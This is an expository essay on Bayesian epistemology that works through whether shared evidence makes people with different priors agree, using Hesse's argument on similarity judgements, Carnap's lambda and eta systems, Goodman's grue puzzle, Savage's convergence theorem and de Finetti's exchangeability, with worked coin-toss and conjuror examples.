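# Whether shared evidence makes experts with different prior judgements agree in their predictions

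## What does it mean to share evidence and still predict differently?

In the Bayesian account of evidence, people express how strongly they believe something as a probability, and revise it by a fixed rule when they get new evidence. The rule determines how far a piece of evidence moves a belief, but not where the belief starts. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore follow the rule correctly, see the same evidence, and still make different predictions.

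The Cambridge philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, pointed out that a new case generally differs in some respect from the cases already seen, so anyone who predicts from those cases has decided beforehand which differences to ignore. The American statistician L. J. Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), granted that reasonable people with the same evidence may disagree, and showed that in certain settings enough further evidence is almost sure to bring them close together. That leaves two claims to test. The first is that evidence supports a prediction only given prior judgements. The second is that enough shared evidence makes those judgements stop mattering. Both could be true, since people might need prior judgements to make any prediction and still come to agree as they share more evidence. How much evidence that takes matters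 a good deal in practice, including for AI, where experts who have read the same research give very different probabilities of disaster.

### Degrees of belief

A degree of belief, or credence, is roughly a level of expectation. Someone with a very low credence for rain tomorrow, for example, will be surprised if it rains (Strevens, *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, 2012). In 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed using the bets a person will accept to put a number on credence, and Bruno de Finetti independently had the same idea in the 1920s (*On rereading Savage*, 2021). In Strevens's example, a person whose credence for rain is 0.5 will gladly accept a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $5 if it does not. She will be indifferent to risking $10 to win $10, and will refuse to risk $15 to win $10.

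Some sets of credences are defective. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She would then have spent $1.20 and would collect exactly $1. Credences are coherent if they don't expose their holder to a sure loss of this kind, and coherent credences obey the laws of probability.

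Incoherence can be harder to spot than that. Savage imagines a person who considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks four or five heads more probable than heads on the first two tosses. Four or five heads occur in 6 of the 32 results, and heads on the first two tosses in 8, so he must give up one of these opinions. Savage would have kept the 32 equal probabilities, and guessed that his readers would too, but he found nothing in the theory that required it.

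Bets are also an imperfect measure of credences. Some people dislike gambling, and Strevens notes that Ramsey himself took credences to be states of mind in their own right, closely but not rigidly tied to betting. Savage thought the betting method works only for tiny stakes, or for people who value every extra dollar equally, and he built his own theory on choices between acts in general. He also admitted that his postulates imply he could work out his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, which he could not do.

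### How evidence changes a belief

A person's prior judgement, or prior, is what she believes before a given body of evidence comes in. In numbers it is a prior probability, though it also includes things that are harder to put a number on, such as which past cases count as alike. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to a piece of evidence. The posterior is the probability that a person gives the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

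P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The conditional probability P(H | E) is defined as the probability that H and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. The rule follows from this definition, so anyone who accepts the laws of probability must also accept the rule.

Conditionalisation is the further claim that a person who learns E should adopt P(H | E) as her new probability for H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states it as a requirement of rationality, provided that E sums up everything the person has newly learned and had a probability above zero beforehand. *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963) equates statistical inference with revising opinions in the light of evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to determine the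 size of the revision.

The rule is easiest to use when it compares two hypotheses by their odds, which are the ratio of one probability to the other:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂))

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The probability of the evidence, P(E), cancels out. The prior odds express the person's judgement before she sees the evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how much the evidence changes those odds.

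Ruth and Karl watch someone toss a coin that is either ordinary or two-headed. Ruth thinks the two possibilities are equally probable, while Karl gives "two-headed" one chance in a hundred. They agree that a two-headed coin always lands heads and that an ordinary one does so half the time, so for both of them each head doubles the odds on "two-headed". Together they see three heads in three tosses, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Ruth's odds on "two-headed" rise from 1:1 to 8:1, and Karl's rise from 1:99 to 8:99.

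| Heads seen, no tails | Ruth: coin is two-headed | Karl: coin is two-headed | Ruth: next toss is heads | Karl: next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 75% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 7.5% | 94.4% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.95% | 95.6% |

After three heads, Ruth is nearly sure of a fourth and Karl thinks it little better than even, though neither has made a mistake. The shared evidence has widened the gap between their probabilities that the coin is two-headed from 49 percentage points to 81. Karl does not think a two-headed coin more likely than not until the seventh head. Ruth's odds stay exactly 99 times Karl's throughout, because each toss multiplies both by the same number, but the difference between their probabilities eventually shrinks as both approach 100%.

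The example is an easy case because the two hypotheses fix the likelihoods, so Ruth and Karl have no room to disagree about them. Many hypotheses outside the casino are vaguer, and two people may disagree about how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The same result can then raise one person's odds and lower the other's.

### Personalism

Not everyone accepts that Ruth and Karl can both be reasoning correctly. Savage sorted views of probability into three families. On objectivistic views, probability belongs to repeatable events such as coin tosses, and people learn it by watching repetitions. Someone who holds such a view would not assign a probability to France becoming a monarchy within ten years. On necessary views, which Savage associated with John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap, probability measures how far one set of propositions logically confirms another,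 regardless of anyone's opinion. If that is right, two people who have the same evidence but assign different probabilities cannot both be reasoning correctly.

Personalism, Savage's position, is the view that probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief. On this view, a rational person's degrees of belief must be coherent but need not match anyone else's. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan write that personalists treat coherence as necessary and sufficient for rational belief.

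One reason to take personalism seriously is that its rival, the logical view, has had trouble supplying priors. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends in part on the hypothesis's prior probability, so a purely logical theory has to derive that prior from logic too. Carnap and others tried to derive it from the grammatical structure of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) reports a wide consensus that this cannot work, because structure alone gives quite unreasonable priors in particular cases, and because no one would judge rival theories of gravitation by their syntax.

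A weakness of personalism is that coherence rules out very little. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, observes that it is coherent to suppose that the future will be quite unlike the past. His example is the dispute between geologists who explained the Earth's rocks by processes still at work, such as erosion and sedimentation, and opponents who invoked upheavals with no present parallel. The rocks were consistent with both accounts. A personalist who required only coherence would have to call almost any prediction reasonable, so long as the person who made it had arranged her other beliefs to fit. Convergence therefore matters a great deal to personalists, who typically argue, as Bandyopadhyay and Brittan put it, that the beliefs of rational people will converge over time, and who rely on this to account for the objectivity of science.

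### What people can agree about

"Agreement" can mean agreeing on a hypothesis, on the next observation, or on the whole sequence of future observations, and two people can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

Savage remarks that a person may give heads a probability of one half on the first toss of a penny without thinking the penny fair. She may be convinced that it is a trick coin that always lands the same way, but not know which way. Another person may be certain that the coin is fair. Both give heads a probability of one half on the first toss, but she gives a 100% chance that the first ten tosses will all come out the same, and he gives 1 in 512. After they both see a single head, she is certain that the next toss will also be heads, while he still gives it one half.

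People can also agree on a hypothesis and still predict differently. Two people may both be 90% sure that a coin is loaded, while one expects heads and the other tails. People can also disagree on the hypothesis and make identical predictions. Suppose one person believes that a coin has two heads, and another believes that it is an ordinary coin which a hidden magnet always turns heads up. They expect the same result on every toss, and no number of tosses will decide between their hypotheses, because the likelihood ratio is always 1. Savage's proof sets aside such cases, where two hypotheses give every result the same probability and the results are therefore irrelevant to the choice between them.

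Agreement about the whole future is the most demanding of the three, because it covers every question about the observations to come, including questions about endless sequences that no one will live to settle. Expert panels usually try to predict something more limited, such as what will happen by the end of next year. Anyone who claims that evidence produces agreement therefore has to specify which predictions the agreement covers.

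### Agreeing and being right

Suppose that Ruth and Karl had both been certain that the coin was ordinary. They would give "two-headed" a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. After a thousand heads in a row, they would still agree that the coin was ordinary, and they would both be wrong if it had two heads. Savage states the general principle that once a person regards something as virtually impossible, no evidence can make it credible to him.

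So experts may agree only because they started with similar judgements, which is plausible if they trained in the same places and read the same books. Experts can also favour the correct answer and still disagree about how probable it is. After a two-headed coin lands heads ten times, Ruth and Karl both think it is very likely two-headed, but Karl still thinks there is about a one in eleven chance that it is ordinary.

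Reaching the truth is a harder standard than reaching agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on inductive logic, any logic of evidence should make it likely that, as evidence accumulates, false hypotheses will be judged probably false and true ones probably true. If two people both meet that standard on the same question, they will end up agreeing, but agreement doesn't guarantee that people have reached the truth.

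### Shared and private evidence

Many disagreements arise because people know different things. Suppose Ruth thought a coin had an even chance of being two-headed because she saw it come out of a conjuror's box, and Karl didn't see this. If she tells him, he revises his opinion, and the difference may well disappear. This kind of disagreement calls for better communication and raises no problem about evidence itself.

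Now suppose that they both saw the box. Ruth thinks that conjurors mostly carry trick coins, while Karl thinks that this one keeps his parking money in the box. They tell each other everything they know and still differ. Only disagreement that remains after people have shared all their information bears on the two claims. Savage was confident that such disagreement exists, and that at least some of the disagreement around us does not come from dishonesty, bad reasoning or poor communication. He believed that reasonable people with the same information and the same tastes need not act alike. He admitted that he had no strong argument for this, and put the burden of proof on those who thought that reasoning could bring complete agreement.

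In practice the two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart. Ruth's opinion of conjurors probably came from conjurors she had seen. Savage supposed that a person's experience, and possibly even her biological inheritance, shapes her opinions without giving her an argument she could present to others. Much of what looks like a difference only in priors may therefore be old private evidence that its owner can no longer list. This has little bearing on the claim that shared evidence makes priors stop mattering, because that claim is about whether new evidence outweighs the old starting points, wherever they came from. It has more bearing on the claim that evidence supports a prediction only given prior judgements. Even if Ruth could recall every conjuror she had ever watched and describe them all to Karl, he would still have to decide whether this one was like them.

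## Why can evidence not favour one prediction without prior judgements?

Karl's difficulty with the conjurors arises in every prediction from past cases. Suppose Ruth has watched a hundred professional conjurors, and every one carried a trick coin. The man in front of her now is an amateur. If she expects him to carry a trick coin too, she has decided that being an amateur makes no difference. Karl may think that amateurs rarely bother with trick coins, so he learns very little about this man from the same hundred conjurors.

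Ruth and Karl have made different similarity judgements, which are judgements about which past cases resemble a new case enough to bear on it, and how strongly. Hesse argued that nobody can predict from experience without making a similarity judgement, and that experience alone cannot supply one.

### The argument from the next instance

Accounts of induction usually start with balls drawn from a bag, where it is natural to treat some of the balls as identical. Hesse points out that cases in nature are not like this, because people who consider everything they know about two cases generally find some difference between them. A doctor who has seen a drug work in a thousand patients knows that the next patient has a different age, address and medical history. If she calls this patient "the next instance", she leaves out those differences.

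The doctor may dismiss a difference between patients, such as their addresses, because she knows it has no effect on how a drug works. But she, or whoever taught her, learned this from other patients, and had to ignore differences among them to learn it. Every causal law she could use to dismiss a difference rests at least partly on earlier decisions to dismiss differences.

The doctor might instead argue that the difference is small compared with the similarities, or that the drug has already worked in patients who varied in many other ways. Both arguments are sensible, but they need justification. One possible justification is that people have often ignored such differences and their predictions have usually come true. This is itself an induction, from cases that involved other drugs, patients and decades. To rely on those cases, the doctor must assume that she may ignore the differences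 between them and the present one, but she was trying to establish whether she may ignore differences at all.

An experiment can test whether a particular difference matters. If the doctor worries about age, she can arrange a trial in older patients, which may settle that question for all practical purposes. But her next patient will still differ from the patients in that trial, if only in the hospital and year of treatment, so at some point she has to judge that the remaining differences don't matter.

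One might try to avoid prior judgements by starting from a neutral position, treating every possibility equally and using the evidence to decide which differences count. Carnap had worked out systems of roughly this kind in detail, so Hesse could test them on a known difference.

### Carnap's λ-system

Carnap worked on inductive logic from the 1940s until he died in 1970. *Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) describes the simplest kind of inference he wanted to capture: after several throws of a die, people usually judge the probability of a six on the next throw to be about equal to the share of sixes so far. Carnap's λ-system, published in 1952, expresses this habit as a formula with one adjustable number, λ (lambda).

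The formula is easiest to understand as a way of counting. A conjuror may or may not be a professional (P₁), and may or may not carry a trick coin (P₂). This gives four combinations, each represented by a box. Before seeing any conjurors, Ruth divides λ imaginary ones equally among the boxes. She then adds each real conjuror she sees to the box where he belongs. Her probability that the next conjuror belongs in a given box is that box's share of the total.

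Suppose she has seen n conjurors, all professionals with trick coins, and knows that the next one is also a professional. Only two boxes are open to him. One holds n real conjurors and λ/4 imaginary ones, and the other holds only λ/4 imaginary ones. The probability that he carries a trick coin is therefore

P(P₂ | P₁ and the n past cases) = (n + λ/4) / (n + λ/2)

With λ = 4, each box starts with one imaginary conjuror. Adding one real conjuror makes the count 2 against 1, so the prediction is 0.67. With λ = 40, each box starts with ten, so the count becomes 11 against 10 and the prediction is 0.52. The larger λ is, the more slowly Ruth learns. At λ = 0 she would be certain after one case, and in the limit of infinite λ she would not learn at all.

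So λ is already a prior judgement. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, denies that the choice of λ is arbitrary. He reports that Carnap tried different values on a range of examples and concluded that λ should be 1 or 2. Maher argues for 2. He considers a property that has a starting probability of one half and for which every possible long-run frequency seems equally likely. After s cases that all have the property, he argues, the next should have it with probability (s + 1)/(s + 2), and only λ = 2 gives that result. A personalist could answer that someone who suspects a coin is two-headed or two-tailed doesn't find all frequencies equally likely. No choice of λ solves the problem Hesse found, so the dispute hardly matters for her purposes.

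### One known difference

Suppose the new conjuror is an amateur. The hundred conjurors Ruth has seen are all in the box for professionals with trick coins, so each of the two boxes for amateurs contains only λ/4 imaginary conjurors. The probability that he carries a trick coin is therefore one half for every λ above zero.

| Past conjurors, all professionals with trick coins | New one a professional, λ = 4 | New one a professional, λ = 40 | New one an amateur, any λ above 0 |
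|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Even if the amateur matched the professionals in age, nationality, training and fifty other respects, the answer would still be one half, because the hundred past cases would all still be in a different box from his. Hesse proved the general result by adapting a theorem that the philosopher Peter Achinstein had published in 1963. The result applies to every measure of confirmation that meets the conditions Carnap had set out by 1952, so the problem isn't limited to one formula within his system.

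Ruth could get a useful prediction by ignoring the fact that the man is an amateur and the others were professionals. With λ = 4, the hundred trick coins would then give 102/104, or 0.98. But Carnap required people to use all their evidence, and if Ruth does so, her prediction is 0.50, where she began, so 0.98 is not even a rough version of the full answer. Since real cases nearly always differ in some known respect, Hesse concluded that anyone who applied the λ-system to the real world would first have to decide arbitrarily to ignore part of the evidence.

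Carnap can fairly be criticised for choosing a bad starting point. Hesse agreed, and looked for a better one that would let Ruth learn from the professionals. Any starting point involves prior judgements, because the probability of the next case given the past ones is P(next and past) divided by P(past), and a person holds both of those probabilities before she sees the past cases. The philosopher Sober states in *No Model, No Inference* that past cases raise the probability of a prediction only if P(next and past) is greater than P(next) × P(past), which means that the person must already have expected the past and the next case to go together.

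People don't always expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, and sometimes they are right not to. Sober imagines an urn of a thousand balls, filled by drawing at random from a source that is half red and half green. Suppose that Ruth, who knows how the urn was filled, takes out 250 balls without putting any back, and all 250 are green. The probability that the next ball is green is still one half, because chance settled the colour of each ball separately. (Sober puts each ball back, but then the next ball could be one already drawn, so the probability would not be exactly one half.) A person who did not know how the urn was filled would suspect that all the balls were green, and would bet heavily on another green one. Both people have seen the same 250 balls, but they have different beliefs about how the urn was filled.

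### Letting similar cases count

If the λ-system requires too exact a match, the remedy is to give similar cases some weight. Hesse set out three conditions that any acceptable theory should meet. Suppose two things are alike in some known respects and different in others. The first has a certain property, and we want to know whether the second has it too.

The evidence should raise the probability that the second thing has the property, at least if the similarities weigh enough compared with the differences.

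II. The probability should be higher when the similarities weigh more compared with the differences, and lower when they weigh less.

III. The probability should be higher if the first thing has the property than if it lacks it.

Achinstein's examples show why all three conditions are needed. A chemist wants to know whether the metal rhodium has some property H. Learning that platinum, a very similar metal, has H should help her. Learning that oxygen has H should help less, and learning that a substance as unlike rhodium as oxygen lacks H should help less still. In the λ-system, her probability that rhodium has H stays at one half after any of these discoveries. A theory that met only the first condition would let her learn from the platinum finding, but it need not give that finding more weight than the one about oxygen.

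Carnap and Wolfgang Stegmüller had outlined a more flexible system in 1959, with a second adjustable number, η (eta). It combines two ways of handling a thing's properties. One counts each property separately, so whether a conjuror is a professional has no bearing on predictions about his coin. The other treats properties jointly and counts only complete combinations of them, as the λ-system does.

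Carnap averaged the prior probabilities from the separate and joint treatments, with weight η on the separate treatment and 1 − η on the joint one. He did this because each treatment alone gives the same probability to some groups that should differ. Three possible groups of four conjurors show the problem. In group A, each of the four combinations of job and coin occurs once. Group B has two professionals with trick coins and two amateurs with ordinary coins. Group C has four professionals, two with trick coins and two with ordinary ones. Before looking, we should think B more probable than A, because its combinations repeat, and C more probable than B, because its members have more in common. The separate treatment gives A and B the same probability, since both contain two professionals and two trick coins. The joint treatment gives B and C the same probability, since both contain two combinations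 that occur twice.

Hesse extended the average to three properties and proved that it meets all her conditions when η lies strictly between 0 and 1. As an example, suppose that λ = 2 and that the chemist knows two properties of rhodium and has examined one other substance. That substance shares one of the two known properties, lacks the other, and has H.

On the separate treatment, both substances have a given property with probability 1/3, and rhodium alone has it with probability 1/6. If rhodium has H, the two substances agree on two properties and differ on one, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/54. If rhodium lacks H, they agree on one property and differ on two, which has probability 1/3 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/108. The odds on H are therefore 2 to 1, and the prediction is 0.67. On the joint treatment, each case has probability 1/96, so the prediction is 0.50. With η = 1/2, the odds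 are (1/54 + 1/96) to (1/108 + 1/96), or 25 to 17, and the prediction is 25/42, or 0.60.

| The one substance examined | η = 0 | η = 1/2 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares both known properties, has H | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Shares one, has H | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Shares neither, has H | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Shares neither, lacks H | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The middle column meets all three conditions. At η = 0, the chemist learns only from a perfect match. At η = 1, she learns as much from oxygen as from platinum, which violates the second condition.

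Hesse's proof concerns a single past case. When there are many, the same formula can make a prediction less probable as similar cases accumulate. Take Ruth's professionals and the amateur again, with two properties, λ = 2 and η = 1/2. The probability that the amateur has a trick coin is 0.58 after one professional with a trick coin and 0.64 after ten, but 0.57 after a hundred. A long run of people who are alike in both job and coin is more probable on the joint treatment than on the separate one, so Bayes' rule gives the joint treatment more weight. On that treatment, the amateur is a new kind of person about whom Ruth knows nothing. This is partly reasonable, since she has never seen a conjuror's job and his coin vary independently, but few people in her place would become less confident about the amateur as they saw more trick coins.

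Huttegger (2019), in *Analogical Predictive Probabilities*, says it is well known that Carnap's original system fails to handle analogy, and that many proposals have been made to fix this. The η-system shows that any such proposal has to include prior judgements. Hesse's conditions rule out the two extreme values of η but do not choose among the rest, so two people can satisfy every condition and still give different predictions from the same substance. The formula also gives every known property equal weight, so a shared hair colour would count for as much as a shared profession unless somebody left hair colour off the list. Someone has to decide which properties to list before the system can work out how much a similarity matters.

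### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a puzzle about such lists. In one version, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit every observation to date, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined from 2050 onwards.

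Both generalisations imply that emeralds examined before 2050 are green, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the two-headed coin and the hidden magnet. Observing green emeralds raises the probability of both generalisations, but Sober concludes that, after any number of these observations, "all green" is more probable than "all grue" only if it was more probable beforehand.

Almost everyone gives grue a tiny prior, and is surely right to. Sober suggests that this is because we believe that emeralds share a physical structure and that physical structure determines colour. He has doubts about Bayesianism in general, and does not think that merely stating someone's priors gives a reason for anything. But he also concludes that a description of the past cannot show that a prediction is even probable without an assumption about how the past is related to the future. So the dependence on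 prior judgements also applies to people who don't express their beliefs as probabilities.

Grue is also an instance of Hesse's argument. All the emeralds in the evidence were examined before 2050, so an emerald first examined in 2051 is known to differ from them. People ignore this difference because they judge that the date on which someone first examines a stone has nothing to do with its colour. If that date were on the list of properties, and green and blue were the only colours allowed, the λ-system would give the 2051 emerald a probability of one half of being green.

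In his later work, Carnap excluded grue by requiring all the basic properties in a family to belong to one "modality", meaning a type of property such as colour, shape or weight. Grue mixes colour with time. Carnap admitted that the idea of a modality needed further clarification, but Maher defends it because he thinks Carnap's explanations and examples let "readers of good will" recognise a modality in most cases. Maher may well be right, but those readers are then relying on an ability to see which properties belong together that they had before they came to the formula.

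### Recognising similarity

Hesse gave this ability a central place in *The Structure of Scientific Inference* (1974). People learn a word like "green" or "dog" from examples. To apply it to something new, they have to notice that the new thing resembles the examples, and they generally notice this before they can say how. Hesse held that this first recognition of similarity cannot be put fully into words. Someone might say that two dogs both have fur or bark, but she learned to apply those words from examples too, so explanations of this kind have to stop at similarities that people simply recognise.

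The recognition is fallible, and people can correct it using laws they accept. Someone who sorts animals by their outline will put whales with fish, and may then expect the next whale to have gills. Zoologists put whales with mammals because the laws they accept connect breathing, blood and the feeding of young, and these predict an animal's other properties better than its shape does. Once they have reclassified whales, different past cases become evidence about the next one. But zoologists found those laws by studying animals they had already sorted into kinds. In Hesse's picture, classifications and laws form a network in which people can revise any part while provisionally relying on the others. No part of it consists of observations that are independent of a prior classification.

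This picture helps to explain what is strange about grue. "Green" is connected to laws about light, pigments and crystals. A person who expected emeralds to turn out blue after 2050 would have to change many other expectations, such as what a spectrometer would show or how the stone's chemistry works. Most people would take that as a good reason to prefer green. But people accept those laws because of past cases, and Goodman's trick works on the laws too, since each has a rival that agrees with it until 2050 and departs from it afterwards. The preference for green is therefore part of what people bring to the evidence, because they could not have got it from the evidence alone.

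Hesse expressed the general assumption behind such preferences as a clustering postulate: roughly, things that are alike in many respects are likely to be alike in others. Accepting it means giving a higher prior probability to worlds in which properties bunch together than to worlds in which they are scattered evenly. Carnap's view that group B is more probable than group A is a small example, because profession and coin go together in group B. The postulate also supports the chemist's preference for platinum over oxygen, since platinum is more likely to belong to the same cluster as rhodium.

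Logic permits a world in which properties are scattered at random, and there the chemist would do no better with platinum than with oxygen. The postulate also cannot be used until someone has decided which similarities count. Emeralds form as neat a cluster under "grue" as under "green", so the postulate cannot replace the similarity judgements on which it depends.

### The limits of the claim

Hesse offered an explication of induction, which means she tried to replace a vague idea with a precise one that serves the same purpose. She wanted to set out what people must be assuming when they learn from experience, and the clustering postulate is one of these assumptions. She did not offer a justification, which would be a proof that the assumptions are true or that predictions based on them will succeed. Pointing out that the world has been clustered so far would not justify expecting it to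 stay clustered, because we would still need a reason to expect the future to resemble the past.

She also did not hold that one set of criteria is as good as any other. The argument from the next instance shows that people need some similarity judgements before they can learn from cases, but not that they may choose these judgements freely or that nobody can criticise them. The case of the whale shows one way a person can come to give up a classification that once seemed obvious.

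Evidence can still change a prediction considerably under this argument. With η = 1/2 and λ = 2, a chemist who learns that platinum has H, when platinum shares both of rhodium's known properties, raises her probability that rhodium has H from 0.50 to 0.75, and is right to do so given her own prior judgements. Another chemist with a different η will change his probability by a different amount. This difference would matter much less if both chemists could keep examining substances until their predictions agreed. The personalists expected such agreement, but Hesse doubted that the personalists' convergence arguments removed the difficulty.

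## Why did the personalists expect data to bring opinions together?

Ruth thinks there is an even chance that a coin is weighted to land heads 60% of the time, and Karl thinks there is one chance in a hundred. They agree that the coin is fair if it isn't weighted, and that the tosses don't influence one another. If the coin really is weighted, 2,000 tosses will almost certainly leave both more than 99.9% sure of it, and they will then give practically the same probability to heads on the next toss.

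Personalists rely on this kind of agreement to explain the objectivity of science. In a 1959 lecture, Savage told statisticians in London that what objectivity we have comes from "the tendency of diverse opinions to converge" as evidence accumulates (printed in Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962, *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*).

### How repeated observations overwhelm a prior

Savage (1972) proves the result for a simple case. A person has a finite list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and she gives the true one a probability above zero. She makes a series of observations, each with a finite number of possible outcomes. Under each hypothesis, each outcome has a fixed probability that is the same for every observation. If she knew which hypothesis was true, earlier outcomes would not help her predict later ones.

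Under these conditions, the likelihood ratios of the separate observations multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

R₁ is the likelihood ratio for the first observation, R₂ for the second, and so on. When Ruth compares "weighted" with "fair", a head has a ratio of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a tail 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A typical hundred tosses of the weighted coin contains 60 heads and 40 tails, so the product of the ratios is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5.

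Savage took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Each head adds 0.182 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and each tail subtracts 0.223. If the coin is weighted, the average contribution to expect from a toss is

I = 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent repetitions is very probably close to the expected value. The sum therefore grows by about 0.020 per toss in the long run, and the likelihood ratio grows roughly like e^(0.020n), where n is the number of tosses.

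The argument works only if I is above zero, and Savage showed that it always is when the two hypotheses give different probabilities to the results. Inverting each likelihood ratio gives the result's probability under "fair" divided by its probability under "weighted". If the coin is weighted, the expected value of these inverted ratios is 0.6 × (0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × (0.5/0.4) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same cancellation happens for any pair of hypotheses that allow the same results. The average of the logarithms of a set of numbers is never more than the logarithm of their average, so the inverted ratios have an average logarithm of at most log 1, which is zero. Inverting a ratio changes the sign of its logarithm, so I is at least zero. It equals zero only if every result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

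The prior odds enter the formula once, as a fixed number, while the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the number of tosses. In a run with exactly 60% heads, Karl reaches even odds that the coin is weighted after about 230 tosses. Someone who began with one chance in a million, odds about ten thousand times lower than Karl's, gets there after about 690 tosses, only three times as many.

Actual runs vary. A weighted coin has nearly one chance in five of landing heads 55 times or fewer in a hundred tosses, and the evidence would then favour "fair". After 1,000 tosses, the chance that the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis is below one in a thousand.

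Opinions can also converge much faster. If people disagree about whether a coin is ordinary or two-headed, a single tail proves it is ordinary, and an ordinary coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing no tails in ten tosses. Savage remarks that we are lucky to find such evidence. Most evidence is more like tosses of the weighted coin, each of which proves very little.

Savage proved that, under certain conditions, a person can be almost certain before seeing any data that enough data will make her nearly sure of whichever hypothesis is true. Another person who meets the same conditions will become nearly sure of the same hypothesis, so the two will agree.

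### How much evidence is enough?

Savage pointed out that the evidence leads people to similar opinions, but not necessarily identical ones. He also denied that any experiment with a length fixed in advance could bring everyone to agree. Suppose that Ruth and Karl decide on 1,000 tosses and see 600 heads. The likelihood ratio is about 560 million, which convinces both. But a third person who initially gave "weighted" one chance in a trillion would now give it only about one chance in 1,800. Another 1,000 tosses with the same result would convince her, but not someone whose initial probability was low enough.

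The statistician R. A. Fisher had argued that if enough data lead people to the same answer whatever their priors, it should be possible to draw valid conclusions from the data alone. Savage replied in his London lecture that this was a mistake, because any given body of data, however strong, still allows a wide range of opinions.

Probably nobody starts with one chance in a trillion that an unfamiliar coin is weighted, as Fisher could fairly object, but a person with that prior would still be coherent. How soon a group will agree therefore depends on which priors its members hold, and we can't learn that from Savage's theorem.

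### Why the gap can widen before it closes

People with ordinary priors can move apart before they come together, as with the two-headed coin. The table shows how Ruth's and Karl's probabilities change as they see evidence for any hypothesis that Ruth first thinks 50% probable and Karl 1% probable. The last two columns give the log-odds, here the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A log-odds of 0 means even odds, 1 means ten to one on, and −1 means ten to one against.

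| Likelihood ratio | Ruth | Karl | Gap in percentage points | Ruth's log-odds | Karl's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 50% | 1% | 49 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.2% | 82 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 50.3% | 49 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Ruth's odds again stay 99 times Karl's, so their log-odds stay 2.0 apart. Shared evidence with an agreed likelihood ratio cannot change that distance, but the corresponding difference in probability can shrink. Going from even odds to a hundred to one on raises a probability from 50% to 99%. Another step of the same size, to ten thousand to one on, raises it by less than one percentage point.

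Ruth's and Karl's probabilities are furthest apart when the evidence puts Ruth as far above even odds as Karl is below them. With these priors, that happens at a likelihood ratio of just under 10. Their probabilities converge after that only because both approach certainty. If the evidence stops at a ratio of 100, their probabilities are as far apart as they were at the start.

Evidence against the hypothesis narrows the gap between Ruth and Karl without widening it first. A likelihood ratio of 1/100 takes Ruth from 50% to 1% and Karl from 1% to 0.01%, so the gap falls from 49 points to 1. But Ruth's odds are still 99 times Karl's, and the two might well act differently. If the hypothesis were that a bridge would collapse this year, Ruth might close the bridge while Karl was still willing to drive across it.

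### Exchangeability

So far Ruth and Karl have considered only a few possible coins, but someone might think a coin could have any long-run frequency of heads from 0 to 1. Statisticians usually describe this as uncertainty about the coin's probability of heads. Personalists can't take that description literally, because they hold that a probability is a person's opinion, and nobody can discover her own opinion by tossing a coin.

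De Finetti avoided this problem with the idea of exchangeability, which is the judgement that the order of a set of observations makes no difference to their probability. If a person judges a series of coin tosses exchangeable, the probability she gives a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, so head-head-tail gets the same probability as tail-head-head.

De Finetti proved that if she judges tosses exchangeable however long the series becomes, her opinions have to take a particular form. Her probability for any particular sequence of n tosses with y heads is

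P(sequence) = ∫ pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ dM(p)

The part after the integral sign is the probability of the sequence if each toss independently had a chance p of landing heads. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of p, using weights from M that total 1. So a person who merely thinks that the order of the tosses doesn't matter must bet exactly as if the coin had an unknown chance of heads, with M as her prior for it.

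Savage explains that M can also be understood without an unknown chance, as approximately her own probability distribution for the share of heads in a large number of future tosses. If a statistician says he doesn't know the coin's chance of heads but is sure that it is at most one half, a personalist can take him to mean that he judges the tosses exchangeable and that his M gives no weight to values of p above one half. He therefore gives ten heads in a row a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

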